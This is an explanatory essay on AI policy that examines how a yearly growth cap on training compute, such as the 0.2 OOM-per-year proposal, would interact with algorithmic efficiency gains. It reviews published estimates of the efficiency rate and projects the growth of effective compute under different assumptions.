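# Algorithmic efficiency gains under a cap on training compute

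## Physical compute, effective compute and what a growth cap limits

A growth cap on training compute limits how much the largest permitted AI training run may grow each year. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes the past decade's gains in capability largely to bigger training runs, which is why a cap appeals to people who want slower AI progress. Runs of that size need buildings full of expensive chips, which a regulator can find and count. But researchers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, and the cap does not limit those savings. How much the cap slows progress depends on how fast the savings arrive and whether they would continue under the cap.

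### What training costs in arithmetic

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, developers give the network an enormous body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens. The network predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

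The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second, the speed of a chip, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.) For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the physical compute of the run, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the network, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes roughly four more operations per parameter. Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP,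 roughly the compute of a leading run at the start of 2022. A token of garbled web text counts the same as a token from a good textbook, so C depends on the amount of data but not on its quality.

What the arithmetic buys follows a fairly regular pattern, which researchers call a scaling law. If developers enlarge the model and its training data together, in sensible proportion, the average prediction error (the "loss") falls along a smooth curve, quickly at first and then ever more slowly. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a compact form of it, which amounts to

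L(C) ≈ L₀ + K × C^(−κ)

where L is the loss, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and K and κ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent κ is small. Suppose it is 0.05: ten times the compute then removes only about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. This is why people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

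Loss is abstract, and it doesn't translate neatly into useful ability. One common measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use estimates in which a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to the index. For comparison, the best models have recently gained 14 points a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from Epoch AI, the nonprofit research institute behind the index.

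### The efficiency multiplier

Everything so far holds the training recipe fixed, but in practice the recipe improves. Someone finds a better network design or a better way to filter the training text, and the same result takes fewer operations. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Their simplest example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Reaching GPT-2's pre-training loss took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, so the efficiency multiplier, A, is about 700 relative to the 2019 recipe. The multiplier is always relative to an older recipe at a stated task.

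Effective compute is the product of the two quantities:

E = C × A

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a recipe three times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴, because the reference recipe would need that many operations to do as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gain in pre-training efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at between 5-fold and 50-fold, and the rise in effective compute at between 10⁵ and 10⁶. Dividing each end of the second range by the matching end of the first gives a factor of about 20,000 for physical compute. Even with a 50-fold efficiency gain, physical compute contributed the larger factor in those years, and a cap on C would have limited that factor.

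The usual graph of this plots capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. The old recipe gives a rising line. A better recipe shifts the whole line to the left by the factor A, so reaching any given capability takes A times less compute. The same shift means that a fixed amount of compute reaches a higher capability, which is the effect that worries people about caps.

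An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, presents the idea this way but warns that the drawing is too simple because it assumes the two lines are parallel. In the formula above, a parallel shift means replacing C with A × C and changing nothing else, with the same A for runs of every size. If a new method also changes the exponent κ, the lines have different slopes, and a method that cuts compute 20-fold in a large run may cut it only 5-fold in a small one. Cunningham and colleagues place the same condition on their own model. Progress must be "scale-free" for capability to depend only on the product of compute and efficiency, and they cite evidence that it is not. If the large savings appear only in large runs, a cap on C also limits A. E = C × A is a sound definition at any one scale, but a value of A measured at one scale may not hold at another.

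### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets, better recipes

News reports about AI becoming more powerful or cheaper tend to blend three developments: chips improve, so a dollar buys more FLOP; companies spend more dollars; and training recipes improve, so each FLOP achieves more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes the first, which it calls hardware price performance, from the third, which it calls algorithmic efficiency. Higher spending requires no technical progress.

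Physical compute grows because chips improve and budgets rise. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023 and that the cost of training is growing 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The estimates cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck, but the proportions are plausible. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending and a smaller part to hardware.

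A cap on FLOP limits what a developer can gain from cheaper chips or a larger budget. If the price of chips halves, a developer already at the cap saves money but can't perform more operations. If investors double the developer's budget, it can't spend the extra money on more operations for that run. Engineering that keeps chips busier or gets more work from each watt also makes FLOP cheaper, but the cap still counts all of them. This engineering is easy to mistake for better algorithms because programmers do much of it.

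A cap on physical training compute does not capture improvements in training methods. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. If so, a cap that allowed GPT-4.5 would also have allowed GPT-5. Such gains are common if Epoch AI is right that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year.

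### A limit that moves

Written out, a growth cap sets the largest permitted run in year t at

C_max(t) = C₀ × g^(t − t₀)

where C₀ is the permitted size in some starting year t₀ and g is the permitted growth factor. A fixed ceiling is the special case g = 1, in which the limit never moves. The difference is easy to lose sight of when people discuss "compute thresholds" in general. *The Closing Window* (2026), which looks at how governments might lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that a fixed threshold has to come down over time, because better recipes eventually bring dangerous models within reach of runs that fall below it. A growth cap moves the other way. The limit rises every year by design, on top of whatever the recipes contribute. Its defenders need a different justification from those who defend a ceiling: they are trying to slow the approach to some level of capability,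 and cannot claim to rule the level out.

Both kinds of rule limit individual training runs, not a company's total compute, and the run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic data generation and other research. A per-run cap doesn't restrict that other 90% unless a single run exceeds the cap, and it doesn't limit the compute used to answer customers' queries.

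A regulator could write the rule in other units. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes caps on total operations from caps on hardware capacity, and mentions that a budget of operations could reset at regular intervals. A hardware cap is looser than a cap on the operations in a run in one respect, because a developer can perform more operations by running the same chips for longer.

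### The 0.2 OOM proposal

The best-known schedule for a growth cap is an informal one from spring 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, by Cleo Nardo, proposed that humanity keep the growth of machine-learning training runs below 0.2 OOM a year from 2020 until 2050. That limit allows growth of 58% a year, which is a doubling every 18 months or a factor of 100 per decade. Nardo took the figure from a suggestion by the researcher Jaime Sevilla and noted that it matches the pace of the field before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom.

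Nardo modelled the proposal on the 2°C target in climate policy, a number that people with different motives and preferred policies could all support. Nardo therefore attached no enforcement mechanism and left the exact measure open, but favoured counting all the FLOP used since a model's random starting point, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on, with an adjustment for major algorithmic innovations.

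The schedule starts from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs at the time, and for year Y permits

log₁₀ C_max = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

Nardo set it against a trend of about 0.5 OOM a year, or a little over threefold. Both lines from the same starting point look like this:

| Year | Limit at 0.2 OOM a year (FLOP) | Trend at 0.5 OOM a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
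| 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

By 2050 the limit reaches 4 × 10²⁹. Growth by a factor of 100,000 takes ten years on the trend and 25 years under the schedule.

Nardo deliberately chose a starting date that had already passed. If the schedule started on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall the talks. The drawback is that the schedule was out of date from the first day. Nardo estimated that GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the schedule would not have allowed until March 2029. One commenter objected that every developer without its own GPT-4 would be accepting second-class status until then, and that few would agree to it.

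The gap has widened since. The 0.5 OOM figure was, if anything, low. Epoch AI had found growth of about 4-fold a year for 2010 to 2022, and in 2024 it revised this to 4-fold to 5-fold. It now estimates 5-fold a year, or 0.7 OOM, for frontier language models, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. The largest run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 80 times the schedule's limit for 2026, and the schedule would not permit a run of that size until 2036.

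Another commenter worried that if the cap rose more slowly than chips improved, unused computing power would build up and be available to anyone who broke the rule. At current rates, the proposed cap of 0.2 OOM a year rises slightly faster than chips improve. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, the cost of a run at the limit will rise by only about 6% a year, whereas training costs now rise 3.5-fold. The cap would therefore leave room for better chips but stop nearly all growth in spending. If it counts only the number of operations, it does not limit improvements in training methods.

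If C is capped and A is not, what happens to E?

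## How fast efficiency has improved, and how the rate is estimated

The answer depends on how fast A rises, and nobody can observe A directly. A clean experiment would train a 2019 recipe and a 2026 recipe at the same size and compare them, but at today's sizes that would mean spending a frontier budget on an obsolete recipe. Researchers instead record the release date, training compute and performance of existing models, and count any improvement that extra compute does not explain as a gain in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the economic growth left over after accounting for added labour and capital.

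Turning the leftover improvement into a multiplier takes one more step, because the researcher has to know how much compute would have bought the same improvement:

yearly multiplier = exp(gain per year at fixed compute ÷ gain per unit of ln C)

Suppose models trained with a fixed amount of compute gain 10 points a year on some test, and ten times the compute adds 20 points. A year of better training recipes is then worth half an order of magnitude of compute, or about 3.2 times as much. If ten times the compute adds only 10 points, the same year is worth ten times the compute. The estimate depends exponentially on the yearly gain divided by the return to compute, so modest errors in that return change the estimate a lot. Most of the disagreement about the rate comes from different values for the return to compute.

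### Where the threefold figure comes from

The usual figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections, the Penn Treebank and two newer ones drawn from Wikipedia. For about 231 of the models, they found all the data they needed: prediction error, publication date, number of parameters and number of training tokens. These models date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude in compute. Researchers have used the same test texts for many years, so old and new models can be compared on one scale.

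The paper starts from a scaling law that splits the avoidable error into a part due to the limited size of the model and a part due to the limited amount of data. It then lets both parts shrink with the calendar:

L = L₀ + (P ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_t × (Y − Y₀)) + (Q ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_t × (Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, L₀ is its floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. P and Q are constants, Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as the model or its training data grow, while α_t and β_t describe how quickly it falls as Y increases.

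A model from year Y trained on D tokens performs as well as a model from the reference year Y₀ would with D × e^((β_t/β) × (Y − Y₀)) tokens, a quantity called "effective data". The ratio β_t/β is the fraction from the general formula, progress per year divided by the return to scale. Effective data doubles every T_D = (β/β_t) × ln 2 years, and effective parameters double every T_N = (α/α_t) × ln 2 years. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates add, and effective compute doubles in a time T_C given by 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

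The researchers tried around 90 variants of the equation. They tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the rest. Their preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results and implied that the compute needed to reach a fixed error halves every 8.4 months. The abstract rounds this to eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year (2^(12/8)), often quoted as "threefold a year".

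The uncertainty around that figure differs between versions of the paper. The first version gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The version that Epoch AI published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The NeurIPS interval is wider, although a lower confidence level should make it narrower, so something besides the confidence level must have changed.

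The main change between the two versions is which interval the abstract reports. The first version quotes the interval for the preferred variant alone, 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval in the conference abstract matches the one that Epoch AI obtained in that version by pooling many variants, 1.7 to 22.5 months (the body of the paper calls this a 95% interval, the abstract a 90% one). The first version also had a pooled interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months for the ten best variants, but did not use it in the abstract. In the conference version, the preferred variant alone gives 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3, which would have supported a rate nearer fourfold a year. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho adds that the wider interval came from updated data, and that a bug in the code had made little difference. The fast end of the range deserves little weight, and the conference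 paper itself advises scepticism about such short doubling times.

The figure covers only pre-training and cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, accounting for roughly six of the ten orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew.

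### Laboratories of unequal quality

The 2024 equation gives every model published in the same year the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this can't be true, because it would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university group all had equally good algorithms in 2025. If laboratories' algorithms do differ, and each laboratory decides how much compute to use partly by how good its algorithms are, the estimate is biased.

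The error can go in either direction. If the laboratories with the best recipes also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation attributes the whole advantage to data. The estimate of β is then too large, and the estimated rate of efficiency gains is too low. If a laboratory with a better recipe instead saves money by beating its rivals with a modest run, while a weaker laboratory compensates with size, large runs look less useful than they are. The estimate of β is then too small, and the estimated rate of efficiency gains is too high because the equation attributes gains from compute to the passage of time.

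To test how much a correlation between quality and dataset size could bias the estimate, Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, made-up differences in quality, and a true efficiency growth rate of 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation within each year was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much Whitfill let quality vary, and nobody knows whether the real correlation is positive or negative.

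One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 rate is too high. In controlled experiments, where the recipe stays fixed, β is about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper estimates about 0.04. The rate of progress is β_t/β, so using 0.37 makes it about nine times smaller. This factor applies to the exponential growth rate, not to the annual multiplier. A multiplier of 2.8 a year is a growth rate of 1.04 in natural-log terms, and one ninth of that is 0.115, or about 12% a year. The halving time would rise from eight months to six years. This calculation assumes that the same correction applies to parameters, but Whitfill works it out only for data. If efficiency improved by only 12% a year, a cap on physical compute would be nearly a cap on effective compute.

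Ho concedes in an essay for Epoch AI that the objection is potentially devastating. But the ninefold correction is probably far too large. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, and a summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes the evidence as weak. The two values of β also measure different things. The 2024 paper generally leaves out the floor L₀, so its exponents describe the fall in the whole loss, whereas the experimental exponent describes the fall in the part above the floor. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 1.9, halving the part above the floor lowers the whole loss to 1.8, a drop of only 5%. The exponent for the whole loss is therefore much smaller, but the time coefficient β_t shrinks for the same reason, so the ratio between them need not change much. Epoch AI's researchers report that including the floor does not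 change their doubling times in practice.

Laboratories know something about their own algorithms when they choose how much compute to use, so almost any estimate based on existing models is still open to this bias. Controlled experiments are the obvious remedy, and so far they have found lower rates of improvement.

### A return to compute taken from single model families

A partial remedy is to measure the return to compute only among models that share a recipe. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does this with benchmark scores, which reflect useful abilities better than text-prediction error does. Models soon reach the top of any one benchmark, so no single test covers many years. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its method places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so that a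 model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models have gained 0.55 a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

They then write

capability = k × ln C + b

where k is the return to compute and b the quality of the recipe. To find k they use three generations of Llama, Meta's family of openly released models. Each generation contributes four models of different sizes that share algorithms and data, so differences in capability within it should come from compute. The average k is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability. With k in hand, they calculate b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. By this estimate, the compute needed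 for a given capability falls sixfold each year.

The three generations disagree badly:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

Llama 3.1 shows how a small k inflates the estimated efficiency gain in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, compute explains less of the observed progress, so b has to explain more. Each unit of b is also equivalent to more compute, because matching it would take a larger increase in compute. In a rough reconstruction, frontier capability rises 0.55 a year while training compute grows about fivefold, and ln 5 is 1.61. With k at 0.20, compute accounts for 0.32 of the rise and better recipes for the other 0.23, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.23 ÷ 0.20), or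 about 3. With k at 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 of the same rise and better recipes for 0.36, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.36 ÷ 0.12), or about 20.

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result and can't explain it, but they found no strong reason to drop it, so their range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Other analyses of the same scores give almost as wide a range. Estimating k from all models at once gives 0.22 and a rate of 2.7-fold. That rate is probably too low, because later models have both more compute and better recipes, and the calculation attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold.

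The paper also expresses the result as capability gained per year at fixed training compute, which may be more useful for judging a cap. Better recipes would add about 0.3 a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half of the recent pace at the frontier. The range is still wide, but it spans a factor of five, compared with fifty for the efficiency multiplier, because this estimate doesn't require converting capability back into compute.

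### The least compute that reaches a given score

A third method doesn't use k. The researcher picks a level of performance, finds the first model to reach it, and then tracks how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the level chosen. Algorithms appear to matter little if early models could reach the level with a bit more compute, and appear to explain nearly everything if the level is so hard that early models might have needed almost unlimited compute.

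The best-known attempt to estimate the rate for language models is Scher (2025), *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher drew a line through the models that successively set records for reaching it with the least compute, and used the slope to estimate how fast the required compute fell.

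The slopes vary widely. At a score of 20, where the line is fitted to eight record holders between March 2023 and July 2025, required compute fell 8.6-fold a year. At 40 it fell 17-fold, at 25 it fell 210-fold, and at 45 it fell nearly 30,000-fold. The median is 16-fold. Scher's weighted average, which gives more weight to the levels with better data, is 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

The median is safer than the weighted average. The level with the 30,000-fold slope begins with xAI's Grok 3, a very large run, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. As Scher acknowledges, algorithmic efficiency did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Leaving out that level would lower the weighted average to about 25-fold. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another large model as a check, the average fell to 44-fold and the median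 stayed at 16-fold.

Ho and colleagues had tried the same method in an appendix. They got rates between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and judged the method less reliable than their main estimate. Scher found this judgment odd because the main estimate takes its k from 12 Llama models. Both criticisms are reasonable, since neither dataset is large enough for a reliable estimate.

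Other doubts concern what the scores mean. A critic who commented on Scher's post noted that developers increasingly train with the benchmarks in mind, that test questions leak into training data, and that newer models often reason at length before answering, which uses compute that the training total leaves out. Scher's own sanity check illustrates the last point. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it did so in its "thinking" mode, generating so many tokens per answer that it cost more to run than the larger model. Scher's overall judgement, which also draws on other evidence, is a 20-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for the following year worked out at about 13-fold, close to Scher's figure despite their disagreement.

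### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. If a better training recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability, that factor describes both kinds of progress. In practice they differ, because later developers can learn from those who got there first.

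The most direct way to learn is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may come close to the large one's scores with a fraction of the compute, and a catch-up estimate records a huge saving because it doesn't count the compute used to train the large model. But distillation does little to advance the frontier. Ho points out in the essay for Epoch AI that if the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling it lets developers reproduce its abilities with less compute but doesn't let another run of 10²⁵ FLOP exceed them. Followers also benefit from knowing that a goal is achievable, and sometimes from knowing how the leader achieved it. However, Scher notes that if extra compute helps very little at the frontier, better algorithms could be a particularly large multiplier there.

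Frontier progress is the rate that matters for a developer already training at the compute cap. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and catch-up progress is 60-fold a year. After a year, some developer can match today's best 10²⁶-FLOP model with less than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But this doesn't imply that a 10²⁶-FLOP run next year will achieve what 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve with today's training methods. Using 60-fold as the growth rate of effective compute under a cap assumes that it will.

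Catch-up progress is relevant to a different concern, which is how soon smaller developers can reach a capability that only the leaders have now. *The Closing Window*, which cites rates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, warns that as compute requirements fall, developers become able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters of chips. A cap that slowed the leaders would probably also slow catch-up progress once followers had closed most of the gap, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

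Frontier progress is harder to measure. It requires knowing what the methods of 2023 would have achieved with the compute of 2026, and nobody ran that experiment. The 2024 paper and the Llama-based estimate extrapolate from scaling laws instead. Their results only approximate the rate that matters under a cap, but they are closer to it than the 16-fold or 60-fold figure.

### A best guess of tenfold a year

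In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviews these estimates and gives a personal best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The guess counts all training compute, including post-training, and Ho adds that it might change from day to day.

Methods with different weaknesses all give estimates of several-fold gains a year, which Ho doubts is a coincidence. A simple comparison supports the lower part of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho estimates a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from the MMLU scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

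Post-training raises Ho's guess. The 2024 figure excludes it, and the later estimates capture it only partly, because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Early reasoning models alone brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests. Anthropic has informally estimated the yearly gain from post-training at threefold, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly gain from pre-training would give ninefold, but Ho does not derive the guess this way and has little trust in Anthropic's number.

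A tenfold gain every year is hard to believe over long periods, as Ho acknowledges. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so this rate implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. Ho's explanation is better data and innovations whose gains grow with the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold saving over the seven years since GPT-2, or about 2.5-fold a year, measured by text-prediction loss alone. If both numbers are right, most of the difference between the two rates must come from things this loss doesn't measure, such as post-training and data chosen for the tasks that benchmarks test. Some of it may also come from developers improving their models' benchmark scores without improving much else, although Ho expects that effect to be small.

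Evidence from outside training research tends to give rates near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's eight-month halving with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, and notes that they agree well. But Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of using models, which makes the agreement less impressive. They measured how fast the price of a fixed level of benchmark performance fell among openly released models, then removed the part due to cheaper hardware. A developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, so prices can fall while training compute rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the price-based rate as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and pools it with the pre-training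 estimates.

Threefold has become the conventional figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate but deliberately uses the more conservative threefold figure to project effective compute. Threefold is defensible for pre-training. A figure between threefold and tenfold is more plausible for everything a developer at the cap could do within a counted run, including post-training, and the evidence does not narrow that range further. Some of the intervals below are statistical, some show the spread across model families or score levels, and two are personal judgements.

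| Estimate | Quantity measured | Period | Method | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024, first version | Pre-training compute for a fixed text-prediction error | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with time terms, preferred variant | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2024, conference version | Same | 2012–2023 | Same, many variants pooled | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 2023–2025 | Return to compute from Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
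| Ho and colleagues, all models | Same | 2023–2025 | Return to compute from all models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, regression | Same | 2023–2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher, median and weighted mean | Least training compute that reaches a fixed score (catch-up) | 2023–2025 | Line through successive record holders | 16× and 57× | 2× to 30,000× (across score levels) |
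| Scher, overall judgement | Catch-up progress, including post-training | 2023–2026 | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of using models at a fixed score, adjusted for hardware | Up to 2025 | Price trend | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× (90%) |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | As of early 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

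## What a growth cap allows if efficiency keeps improving at its usual rate

This section assumes that a growth cap limits physical compute but doesn't change how fast the efficiency multiplier grows. This probably understates the cap's effect, since researchers use compute to find better training methods, and some methods help only in large runs. But people make the same assumption, usually without stating it, whenever they multiply a capped compute allowance by "threefold a year". The results below are calculated from published rates and are only as reliable as those rates.

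If physical compute grows by a factor g each year and the efficiency multiplier by a factor a, effective compute after t years is

E(t) = E₀ × (g × a)^t

where E₀ is the starting value. In orders of magnitude the two rates simply add:

log₁₀ E(t) = log₁₀ E₀ + t × (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ a)

If training compute grows at a capped rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and efficiency triples each year (0.48 OOM), effective compute grows by 0.68 OOM a year, or 4.75-fold. About 70% of that 0.68 OOM comes from efficiency gains, which the cap doesn't cover.

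### What the cap costs in effective compute

Four values of a cover most of the evidence. Threefold is the conventional figure for pre-training, sixfold is the main estimate of Ho and colleagues, and tenfold is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which includes post-training. The lowest value, 1.58, comes from small-scale experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* derives it from their results for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. It leaves out better data, and the largest runs now use hundreds of millions of times as much compute, so it is closer to a floor than to a central estimate. (It also happens to equal the growth factor of the 0.2 OOM cap, which is a coincidence.)

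The table combines these with three growth rates for physical compute: no growth, growth at the cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. The last column compares growth in OOM.

| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Compute frozen (g = 1) | Cap of 0.2 OOM (g = 1.58) | Trend (g = 5) | Share of trend growth left under the cap |
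|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58× | 1.58× (0.20 OOM) | 2.5× (0.40 OOM) | 7.9× (0.90 OOM) | 44% |
| 3× | 3× (0.48 OOM) | 4.75× (0.68 OOM) | 15× (1.18 OOM) | 58% |
| 6× | 6× (0.78 OOM) | 9.5× (0.98 OOM) | 30× (1.48 OOM) | 66% |
| 10× | 10× (1.00 OOM) | 16× (1.20 OOM) | 50× (1.70 OOM) | 71% |

If a = 3, the cap leaves 58% of the growth in effective compute but only 29% of the growth in physical compute. Anyone who looks only at the FLOP count will therefore think the cap is about twice as strict as it is.

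In every row the cap divides yearly growth by the same factor, 5 ÷ 1.58, or about 3.2. Faster efficiency gains make that factor a smaller part of the total, so the share left rises from 44% to 71%. Someone who thinks algorithms improve slowly should therefore expect more from a cap than someone who thinks they improve fast.

On the same numbers, the effective compute that the trend would reach in ten years takes about 17 years under the cap if a = 3, and about 14 if a = 10. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* uses a slower trend of 0.5 OOM a year, and its schedule takes 25 years to reach the training compute that this trend reaches in ten. Including a threefold yearly efficiency gain in both the trend and the schedule shortens the 25 years to about 14.

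At a = 3, a cap of 0.2 OOM a year lets physical compute grow tenfold in five years while algorithmic efficiency improves by 3⁵, or 243-fold, so effective compute grows about 2,400-fold. It would grow about 760,000-fold without a cap and 243-fold with compute frozen. The total depends much more on a than on the choice between this cap and a freeze. Under the same cap, five years bring growth of about 100-fold if a is 1.58 and a million-fold if a is 10. The evidence on a therefore leaves a range of about four orders of magnitude, while choosing the cap over a freeze adds about one.

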